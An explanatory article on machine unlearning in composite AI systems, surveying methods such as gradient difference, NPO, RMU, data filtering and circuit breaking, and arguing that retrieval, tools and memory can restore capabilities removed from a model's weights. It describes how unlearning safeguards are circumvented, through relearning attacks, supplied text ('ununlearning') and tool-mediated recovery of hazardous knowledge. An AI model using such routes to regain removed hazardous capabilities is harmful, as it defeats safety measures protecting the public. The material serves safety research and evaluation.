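# Removing a capability from one component of a composite AI system

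## What does it mean to remove a capability from one part of an AI system?

Most artificial intelligence in everyday use is a composite system, in which several components produce an answer or an action together. These components can include a language model, a collection of documents, a search tool and other models, and developers can change or replace each one separately. Sometimes developers try to remove a capability from one component, usually the language model. A capability is something a model or system can do when it tries, as distinct from something it is willing to do. Developers may want to remove one because of a copyright claim, a request to erase personal data, or the fear that a model could help someone make a weapon. Whether the whole system also loses the capability depends on what the other components hold and can do.

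In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) further trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, to behave as though it had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels. The original training took more than 184,000 hours of processor time, while the further training took about one. Before the change, the model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger as Harry's two best friends, but afterwards it answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Its general abilities changed little. For example, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, went from 57.7% to 56.0%.

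Now suppose a developer connects the altered model to a web search tool, and a user asks about Harry's friends again. The model sends a query, the tool adds an encyclopedia article to the model's input, and the model copies two names from it. The model itself has not changed. This result might still satisfy a publisher who worried only about the system reproducing long passages, but not anyone who wanted a system that couldn't name Harry's friends.

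### The parts of a composite system

When a user asks a voice assistant that question, an encoder converts the spoken words into lists of numbers that the rest of the system can use. Encoders can do the same for images and text. The system then adds the question to the model's input text, along with the developer's instructions and whatever the user said earlier. The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, determine which words come next. A model trained on the novels stores what it learned from them in its weights, but it can also use information that a person or another component put in the input text for this exchange only.

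Several components exist mainly to supply that input. A store is a searchable collection of documents or records outside the weights. Retrieval finds stored or online text and adds it to the input before the model answers. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. They return information, and some also act on the world. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Its memory is a store that the system writes for itself, with notes on past conversations, summaries and a profile of the user. Other models may plan, check or answer instead. At the end, a decoder turns numbers back into speech, pictures or text.

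*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), represents such a system as components joined by arrows. Each arrow shows that one component copies from another, derives from it, synchronises with it or may influence it. These links matter because one fact can be stored in several places. In the survey's example, an old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached response, a saved answer that the system reuses. Deleting the record leaves the address in the summary and the cached response. The survey uses the term "split forgetting" for cases where removal succeeds in one place but another path still exposes the information. For agents, *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the paths to three: the weights, persistent memory and tool calls. The Harry Potter model with a search engine uses the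 tool-call path. This is tool-mediated recovery, in which a tool returns an answer that the agent's model no longer recalls, and the agent gives that answer.

### Knowledge, skill, willingness and access

The word "capability" covers four things that can vary separately in practice. Knowledge is the facts a model can recall from its weights, such as the names of Harry's friends. Skill is what it can do with facts from any source, such as reasoning from them, carrying out a procedure, or writing a story in a given style. Willingness is whether it answers when it can. Access is what the system can reach and has permission to use.

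A model can have knowledge without the skill to use it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and warned that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may lack the reasoning ability to combine what it recalls into the required sequence of steps. Reasoning can also make up for missing knowledge, since a model can often use related facts to work out one it no longer recalls directly (*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, 2026). For example, a model that no longer recalls the name of Ron's sister can work it out if it still recalls the children of Ron's parents.

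A model may also keep a skill after it forgets the material it learned the skill from. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make it forget them. The model might no longer reproduce any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics than it was before it trained on them. They call what remains a derived capability and argue that a test limited to the original questions cannot detect it.

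Willingness is the easiest of the four to change, but the change is the least secure. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge and skill remain, and users find phrasings that get around the refusal. Removing access also leaves skill intact. Without its search tool, the Harry Potter system can't look things up, but the model is still as good at searching as before and can resume when the tool returns. Xu and colleagues describe a method, ToolDelete, that does the reverse: it trains a model to lose its learned ability to use chosen tools, without changing its permissions. When they used it to remove one model's ability to use a fifth of its tools, performance on tasks needing those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the other tools stayed at about 73.

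### How the methods work

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the material in question. Most safety work uses "unlearning" more loosely, for any further training or editing of a finished model that makes it lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. This looser aim requires someone to draw a boundary between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep, which is difficult. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

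In practice developers draw the boundary with two lists. The forget set holds the questions a model should no longer answer after removal, and the retain set those it should still answer. The most common baseline, gradient difference, works directly on both. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write it as

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $S_F$ for the forget set and $S_R$ for the retain set. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers: it is the average, over the words or word-fragments of each answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave them. Ordinary training lowers this number. Here the procedure draws an example from each set, computes both losses, adjusts the weights slightly so that $L_{\text{diff}}$ falls, and repeats. Because of the minus sign, the loss on the forget set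 rises while the loss on the retain set goes down. Some versions multiply the retain term by a coefficient, and setting that coefficient to zero leaves plain gradient ascent, which pushes against the forget set with nothing to protect the rest.

The negative term has no lower bound, because an answer's loss grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The procedure can therefore keep improving its score by wrecking the model. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes through the data. Eldan and Russinovich pointed out that if the novels contain the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its handling of the phrase "my name is". They also noted that penalizing "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend tends to make "Hermione" more likely.

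They therefore trained the model towards a plausible alternative, the word that a model ignorant of the books would have chosen. To estimate it they first trained a copy of the model even harder on the novels and noted which next words gained in score. They also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with generic replacements ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), and ran the original model on the translated text to see what it would predict there. Marking down the words that the over-trained copy favoured gave

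$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

where each $v$ is a list of scores for every possible next word, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and ReLU replaces negative differences with zero. In the combined method the baseline scores come from the translated text. The final step was to train the original model on the real text with these generic words as its targets. About 150 small updates sufficed.

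Preference-based methods address the lack of a lower bound in gradient ascent's objective. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each answer in the forget set as a bad response and compares its probability with the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns. Once the answer has become much less likely than it was under the original model, its effect on the weight updates shrinks, which guards against the runaway damage of gradient ascent. A related approach trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions in the forget set. This changes the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues class it with refusal training.

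Representation-based methods target a model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce as it processes text. One such method, which Li and colleagues introduced as CUT and later papers call RMU, changes the weights so that hazardous text pushes the activations towards a meaningless direction, while keeping the activations on harmless text close to the original model's. The model becomes unreliable on the whole topic, which can affect skill as well as recall. How well the method preserves other abilities depends on how well the harmless sample covers what users will need.

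Data filtering acts earlier, when developers leave chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Deep Ignorance models, for example, were trained from scratch without text on biological threats. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "removal" for this kind of retraining and its close equivalents because, they argue, nobody can find and delete a single item in a model's weights as one would in a database. They also show that filtering is limited, because it acts on discrete items of data and a model generalises from whatever is left. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although its training data contained him only in people's personal photographs. Dropping the seven Harry Potter novels from a training set would likewise leave the reviews,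 fan sites and encyclopedia entries about them.

Record deletion applies to stores and memories. It removes the system's access to a record but doesn't change the weights. Complete deletion must also cover every derived copy, including summaries, search indexes and caches. An output filter sits between the model and the user and blocks certain answers. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system still contains that knowledge in the filter even if the image model has none.

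### Why removal and suppression look alike

The simplest test of forgetting is to ask the model the questions in the forget set and count its correct answers. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or still has them but no longer produces them in reply to that kind of question. The second case is suppression, a change that stops a capability from showing while the underlying knowledge remains.

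Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had removed the information, the retraining should not have improved the model's accuracy on that fifth. Instead, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts learned in its main training. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at settings where the model lost little of its other knowledge. Li and colleagues had reported that adversarial prompts and simple probes of the activations failed to recover what their method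 removed. Both findings can be correct, but the later one suggests that those attacks were too weak to establish whether the knowledge was still there.

A smaller experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) indicates that such training may mostly suppress the form of a reply. After unlearning, a model did not name a fictitious author born in Kuwait City when asked, but it usually completed the name correctly when the experimenters supplied the answer sentence up to that point. The experimenters added those words to the input by hand. In a composite system, stores and tools constantly add text to the input, so suppressed knowledge may be easier to elicit there than in a model tested alone.

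*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument in the same direction. It divides a language model into a backbone, which builds an internal representation of the text, and a decoder, which here means only the last stage, where the representation is turned into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can leave almost no information about it in the output. Some information still remains in the representation, because the representation depends only on the backbone. The argument doesn't rule out removing that information by changing the backbone thoroughly, but according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), forgetting that would hold against someone with full access to the weights remains an open challenge.

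Yoon and colleagues grant that suppression, or keeping information out of the outputs, is often enough when the only goal is to control outputs. Suppression gives a weak guarantee when users can retrain the model or when other components change the model's inputs.

### The benchmarks and the hazards behind them

Four test collections recur in this research.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What counts as success |
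|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 200 invented authors, 20 questions on each, of whom the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 | Answers statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that never trained on the forget set |
| MUSE | Books and news articles | Six criteria, including no verbatim recall, no recall of the facts and no privacy leakage |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge about public figures | Failure on fill-in-the-blank, question-and-answer and adversarial probes |
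| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, through proxy questions | Lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with general ability preserved |

TOFU sets the strictest standard, and none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried met it, even when the task was to forget only two authors. But TOFU's facts are invented, so experimenters must first teach them to the model in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on facts learned this way can overstate how robust unlearning is for facts from the main training. RWKU and WMDP use real knowledge but have no retrained model for comparison, so Yoon and colleagues think both measure suppression.

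WMDP is the paper that links this work to catastrophic risk. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as protection against misuse in biology, chemistry and cyberattack because users can get past a model's refusals, and an unlearned model should then contain no dangerous knowledge for them to extract. They saw this as one measure among several, alongside screening of synthetic DNA orders, and suggested serving the unlearned model to the public while approved researchers keep access to the original. Their 4,157 questions (the number differs between versions) cover the precursors, neighbours and components of the most sensitive material but deliberately leave out the material itself. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack.

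That inference applies to a model that can't look anything up. Li and colleagues say that some areas their biology questions cover consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find in routine online sources. A model with a search tool can look in the same places, so we can't tell from a low score without the tool how well it would do with it.

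## When does a change in one part change what the whole can do?

How well the model performs with the tool depends on whether the tool can replace the knowledge the developer removed. Two components are substitutes if either can do the other's job, so the system can still perform the task when only one is removed. For example, the names of Harry's friends in a model's weights and the same names in an online encyclopedia are substitutes. A component is necessary if the system cannot perform the task without it. If a user asks for the names aloud and the system has only one speech encoder, disabling that encoder prevents the system from answering, even if the answer is in the model's weights.

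A component can also be necessary for one way of reaching an answer and irrelevant to another. The encyclopedia article helps only if the model can read it and pick out the names, but a model that recalls the names doesn't need the article. Safety engineers have a method for analyzing such cases.

### Cut sets

Fault-tree analysis starts from an event that engineers want to prevent, the "top event", and works back to the smaller events that could cause it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) build these trees from two basic connections in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. An OR gate means any one of several faults is enough to cause the next fault, while an AND gate means all of them must occur. In one of their examples, a power line loses its supply only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail.

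A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The three power failures form a minimal cut set. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with only one event a single point of failure, which corresponds to a necessary component.

A developer who removes a capability wants the top event, the loss of that capability, to happen. Redundant parts, which help keep a spacecraft running, are therefore an obstacle. Here, a cut set is a set of parts such that removing all of them blocks every route to the capability.

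Suppose a model can recall the names of Harry's friends from its weights, read them in a company's document store, or read them on the web through a search tool. This system has two minimal cut sets, which are sets of parts that stop it from giving the names only when all of them are removed. One consists of the recalled knowledge and the model's ability to find an answer in a passage. The other consists of the recalled knowledge, the stored document and the search tool. Unlearning the names removes only the recalled knowledge, so the system can still look them up. Few developers would also remove the ability to find an answer in a passage, because the model would then be of little use, so most would have to remove the stored document and the search tool as well.

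If someone then adds another search tool, those three removals are no longer enough. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to set the system's boundary before they draw the tree, and to record what they assume about anything just outside it. For a composite AI system, that boundary is the access boundary, the stated list of stores, tools and models that the system may use in a test or deployment. Without this list, nobody can check a claim that the system lacks a capability.

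### The arithmetic

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of questions from its weights alone, and a store contains the answers to 70% of them. Assume that the model can use whatever the store contains, and that the two sources fail independently, so that a gap in one makes a gap in the other neither more nor less likely. If either source is enough, the system fails only when both do, and it answers

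$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.88$$

or 88% of the questions. Unlearning now cuts the share that the model can answer from its weights to 5%. The system still answers

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.715$$

or 71.5%. The model's own score has fallen by 92%, and the system's by 19%.

Now suppose that each question needs one fact from the weights and another from the store. The system falls from 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% to 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%, a cut of 92%, the same as in the model alone. A developer who tested only the model would see it drop from 60% to 5% in both cases.

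The independence assumption matters a great deal. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that when one fault affects another, the analyst has to define the second as "B given A". The 0.3 should therefore be the store's failure rate on the questions the weights miss, which may be far from its average rate over all questions.

| How the gaps overlap before unlearning | Either source is enough | The system needs both |
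|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% → 71.5% | 42% → 3.5% |
| The weights also miss every question that the store misses | 70% → 70% | 60% → 5% |
| The two sources never miss the same question | 100% → 70–75% | 30% → 0–5% |

In the second row, where both parts fail on the same questions, unlearning has no effect on a system with substitutes, because the store already held everything the model could recall. However much the failures overlap, the system succeeds at least 70% of the time if a substitute is intact, and at most 5% of the time if it needs a component that works only 5% of the time.

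In real systems, the model's gaps and the store's gaps are unlikely to be independent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that when 13 language models were tested on facts from Wikipedia, recall failures were concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reversed the usual direction of a fact. Documents about rare facts are presumably scarce too, which would push an ordinary system towards the second row. Unlearning is different because the developer chooses what the model forgets. Eldan and Russinovich chose some of the best-documented facts in popular fiction, where a general store would have few gaps. Obscure technical details may be missing from both the model and the store. A developer therefore needs to know how well the store covers the forget set in particular.

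### Measured systems are less tidy

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 1,000 questions generated from recent Wikipedia articles, first without documents and then with five retrieved ones. On questions that needed a single step, GPT-5 answered 39.4% correctly from memory and the smaller GPT-5 mini 12.9%. With documents they reached 83.5% and 81.0%, so the threefold difference almost disappeared. The comparison only resembles removing a capability, because these are two different models.

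The gap was even smaller than the independent case predicts. In that case, GPT-5's two scores would imply that retrieval alone is enough for about 73% of the questions, so GPT-5 mini should have scored about 76%. It scored 81%, which would be expected if retrieval also worked well for most of the questions GPT-5 could answer from memory, though GPT-5 mini may instead have made better use of the documents.

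Do and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly on its own and whether retrieval found all the right documents. (They analysed questions with a false premise separately.) If the two sources were perfect substitutes, the system would score 100% whenever at least one succeeded and 0% when neither did. GPT-5 scored 96.9% when both succeeded, 87.9% with only its own knowledge, 84.4% with only the right documents, and 53.7% with neither. The other seven models scored between 40% and 54% with neither. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents contained the answer, or gave enough context for the model to deduce or recall it. An analyst who listed only the model's own knowledge and the right documents would miss this third route, and would wrongly expect a cut set that blocks those two to remove the capability.

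A component can also fall between replaceable and strictly necessary. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a compliance assistant that reached 87.4% accuracy in a sample of 300 when its design met four specifications. Dropping any one of them lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 percentage points. The paper calls the pieces "individually necessary", which is fair if the assistant must be reliable enough to deploy. But an assistant that is still right at least 62% of the time has kept most of its capability, so a similar drop in a hazardous capability would not count as removing it.

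### The non-compositionality theorem

When a system needs both its weights and the store to answer a question, someone who tested them separately would find no capability in either, although together they answered 42% of the questions in the example. Spera (2026) proves formally in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that this can happen.

The proof treats a capability as something that a system either has or lacks. Rules connect the capabilities. A rule $(S, T)$ means that a system with everything in the set $S$ also gains everything in the set $T$. In Spera's travel-booking example, a user profile, a flight search and a hotel search jointly make it possible to find the best combination of prices. To find out what a starting set $A$ leads to, one applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$.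 If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, $A$ is safe when

$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing$$

which means that nothing forbidden follows from $A$. According to the theorem, two sets can each be safe when their union is not.

The smallest case has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and the forbidden $f$, and a single rule by which $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. A component with only $u_1$ can't trigger the rule, so its closure is just $\{u_1\}$. Likewise, the closure of a component with only $u_2$ is $\{u_2\}$. The two components combined have the closure $\{u_1, u_2, f\}$. This example proves the theorem, which asserts only that such a case exists. The rule has to require both capabilities, because if every rule had a single condition, one could trace $f$ back step by step to one starting capability, and the component that held it would have been unsafe by itself.

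In the Harry Potter system, $u_1$ could be the model's ability to read a passage, $u_2$ the encyclopedia article, and $f$ the ability to name Harry's friends. The unlearned model can't name them alone, and an article can't answer questions, but the model can name them by reading the article. When a capability requires both parts, as here, testing each part separately misses it. If the parts were pure substitutes, so that either alone was enough, testing each one would be sufficient within this framework. The usual mistake in that case is to test only the model.

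In Spera's framework, a minimal unsafe set leads to something forbidden but becomes safe if it loses any one member. A system is unsafe exactly when it contains such a set, so a developer has to remove at least one member of each, including sets that would rebuild a missing fact from related ones. The removed members form a cut set. There can be very many minimal unsafe sets. A task with ten requirements and two interchangeable suppliers for each has 1,024 working combinations, although removing both suppliers of any one requirement blocks them all.

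Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and grants that the phenomenon is not new in logic, and that security researchers have long studied how separate permissions can combine to give someone more access than intended. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database research, and concludes that it needs no new theory of computation. The original theorem establishes that when joint requirements exist, passing every component test guarantees nothing about the whole. But computing a closure for a real system requires knowing its rules, and nobody has written down the rules for a language model with a set of tools.

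Real capabilities also work only some of the time. A companion paper by the same author, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), cites a proof that the result still holds when rules fire with some probability, although the main paper lists this as an open question. The smallest case shows the basic point. If the joint rule succeeds with probability $p$, each part alone has no chance of producing $f$, but the pair produces it with probability $p$, which exceeds any safety threshold set below $p$. The harder problem is calculating the risk when successes are correlated, as in the table above.

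Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of them. In one benchmark, an automated rule identified the requirements, and a tenth of the records were checked by hand. A replication on two further benchmarks was still pending. This suggests that joint requirements are common in ordinary tool use, but it doesn't measure how often harmless parts combine into a dangerous whole.

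Two of the paper's other claims are wrong. The first is that each added capability brings diminishing returns. In the three-capability case, adding $u_2$ to an empty system yields one capability, but adding it to a system that has $u_1$ yields two. The second is that checking whether a given set is minimally unsafe is computationally hard (coNP-complete). The paper's own fast algorithm can check this by computing the closure once for the whole set and once with each member left out. The central theorem depends on neither claim.

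### When every part meets its specification

Safety engineers had drawn a similar lesson from accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from those in which every component meets its requirements and the harm comes from their interaction. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander through such an interaction. The landing legs normally produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software took these signals for touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, so making either more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft.

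An unlearned model with a search engine has the same structure. The model meets its specification by scoring low on the forget set, and the search engine meets its own by returning relevant pages. The comparison is imperfect because Leveson is concerned with losses nobody intended, whereas someone who wants a hazardous answer may deliberately look for a combination that provides it. If anything, the possibility of a deliberate search makes untested combinations more important.

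Leveson considers fault trees inadequate when they focus on component failure. This criticism applies only partly to a cut set for a capability, because it lists working routes instead of broken parts, but it still covers only the routes the analyst thought of. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. A sister ship had earlier crossed safely with its doors open. On the *Herald*, shallow water, the ship's speed and a car deck without dividing walls also contributed. Different people made the decisions about ship design, harbour design and scheduling, and they didn't know how their choices would combine. The companies that train a model, run a search engine and assemble the product can easily be unaware of how their own choices will combine.

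Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this argument to AI. They class scores on safety and alignment benchmarks as properties of a component. Responsible design requires these properties, but they don't establish that a system in use is safe. They also criticise the habit of multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate parts and then ignoring the risk because the result is tiny. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that a system's boundary include the conditions for an accident that its designers have some control over. If a company makes its model unlearn a topic, the system would include the company's document store and any search tool it connects to the model, but not the public library.

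Developers can also change the connection between parts. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that eliminating hazards and separating parts usually improves safety more than adding protective devices. They attribute air traffic control's safety to a design that divides the airspace into sectors and limits the handoffs between them. In a composite AI system, a developer could keep both the model's reading skill and a sensitive document, but block the document from the model's input. This works only if the same content can't reach the model by another route, such as a summary in an agent's memory.

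## Does retrieved text give a model back what it has lost?

If a sensitive document does reach the model's input, the result depends on whether the model can still read and reason about it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a capable model can. In the problem they call "ununlearning", someone puts knowledge that a model has lost, or never had, into its input, and the model answers as if it had always known it. This relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a description or a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

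### The cat, the tiger and the zebra

Shumailov and colleagues divide a model's knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which follow from them. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer forbids all questions about tigers and completely removes the concept from the model. The model still has "cat", as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. A user can then restore the missing concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model could no longer reason about zebras. The same conflict arises when a developer wants a model to help with school chemistry but not with explosives.

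Shumailov and colleagues write the result as

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden knowledge. With the right prompt, the unlearned model gives roughly the answers that the original gave without it.

Even a perfect unlearning algorithm would not help, because it would only produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forbidden material, and a user can explain tigers to that model too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They also doubt that teaching a model to treat a subject as off limits is enough, because the developer would have to foresee every harmful use, and a refusal can reveal to a malicious user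 which ideas are worth pursuing.

*UnUnlearning* argues from examples and reports no measurements. It assumes that the model keeps the axioms and reasons well enough to use them. The first assumption may not always hold. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes a method that searches a model for chains of facts from which it could work out a forgotten one. The method then removes a set of facts that breaks every chain it found, choosing the set in which the model has the least total confidence. The paper reports that this produces much deeper forgetting than removing the target fact alone and still preserves the model's usefulness, so a developer can sometimes remove axioms without ruining the model. But the method breaks only chains inside the weights. If a model has forgotten that Ron and Ginny are siblings and who Ginny's father is, it can still work out that they are siblings from a web page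 that names her parents.

Text from the forget set does not always restore lost knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a small test on a 6-billion-parameter model that had gone through gradient ascent. Placing five examples from the forget set before each question did not bring the knowledge back. However, five examples will rarely contain the answer to the next question, so the test shows that reminders failed to revive what this model had lost. Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with text that supplies the lost knowledge directly.

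### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues came close to testing the ideal case. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word-fragments). They used all the data for one model and versions without documents related to biological threats for the others.

The filter's first stage flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. Another language model extracted these terms from the scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set. This stage flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific text. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents checks the flagged documents and clears those it classifies as harmless. The two stages together added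 less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't always use both stages. Their "strong" filter discards every suspect document without using the classifier. Their "weak" filter does the same in the main phase and uses the classifier only in the final phase.

| Filter | Documents removed (main phase, final phase) | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, without seeing the options | General knowledge (MMLU) |
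|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.42%, 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.42%, 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The filtered models scored about that when they couldn't compare the options, and somewhat higher when they could. The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but the remaining questions may still contain some clues.

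The word list catches about 98% of the papers it should, but in the two test collections only 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were actual targets. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to reduce this waste by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It uses medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tries to preserve neighbouring knowledge of biology.

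O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could use the missing knowledge when it was supplied. They took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the abstracts (closed-book) and once with them (open-book).

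The paper shows the results in a bar chart without exact figures. EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, describes the filtered model as close to random guessing in the closed-book test and close to the unfiltered model in the open-book test. This supports Shumailov and colleagues' most important point, because even a model trained on hardly any of the material could use it once it was in the input. It is a weaker test of their tiger argument, since the abstract contained the answer and the model had nothing to derive.

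The filtered model still scored slightly below the unfiltered one when the abstract was in its input. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may come from combining knowledge in the weights with information in the input. This fits the scores Do and colleagues reported for GPT-5, which did best when it had the right documents and could also have answered from memory.

Other experiments find that models can read well about things they don't know. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymised text so that they would store as few facts as possible. One 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% on a standard test of facts without a passage to consult, compared with 40.3% for a model trained on ordinary text. When answering from a supplied passage, the models trained on anonymised text had confidence levels that were a better guide to whether they were right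 than those of the ordinary models.

Larger and newer models behave similarly when they lack the knowledge a task needs. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) tested five reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on classifying 1,349 enzymes. All of them did badly without reference information. With it, their scores at the most detailed level of classification were within six percentage points of one another in each setting, except for one model in one setting. For this task, having the information mattered more than which model or method used it.

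### Circuit breaking

Filtering takes away knowledge and leaves the ability to read about it. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested alongside it, interferes with the reading. Like RMU, it works on the model's activations. A developer adds small trainable modules at several layers of a finished model and trains them with two aims. On harmless text the activations should stay as they were. On text from the forget set they should become orthogonal to the original activations, which means

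$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{original}} = 0$$

where each $h$ is the list of activations at one layer. The new activations then have no component in the old direction, so the later layers can't make use of whatever information that direction carried. A passage from a search tool goes through the same layers as a question from a user, so the model's processing of the passage is scrambled too.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models and repeated the open-book test. These models resisted answering correctly even though the abstract contained the answer. A variant that trains the model against deliberately disturbed activations gave similar results. No defence they tested held against every combined test. Filtering withstands further training much better than circuit breaking does, but it did not stop supplied text from restoring the capability, as circuit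 breaking did.

### Unlearning that damages reading

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found the same kind of damage in ordinary unlearning and set out to repair it. They taught two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, about TOFU's invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods meant to make them forget 5% of those authors. They then asked the models about that 5%, with and without a passage that contained the answer. They call the ability to use the passage "contextual utility".

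In one case the passage said that a writer named Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, and the question was where she grew up and how this might have influenced her writing. The Gemma model answered Tokyo after unlearning with NPO, and produced a string of meaningless syllables after unlearning with RMU.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded each answer against the correct one. Its grades matched a human judge's on 97.5% of a sample of 120. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the six methods. One of them, UNDIAL, trains the model towards altered answers instead of only penalising the correct ones.

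| Model and method | Closed-book | Open-book | Closed-book after repair | Open-book after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

A developer who looked only at the usual measures would miss the problem. On Gemma, RMU had the lowest closed-book score of the three methods and the highest score on questions outside the forget set, yet the model could not use a passage about a forgotten author at all. Plain gradient ascent and gradient difference also brought Gemma's open-book performance close to zero.

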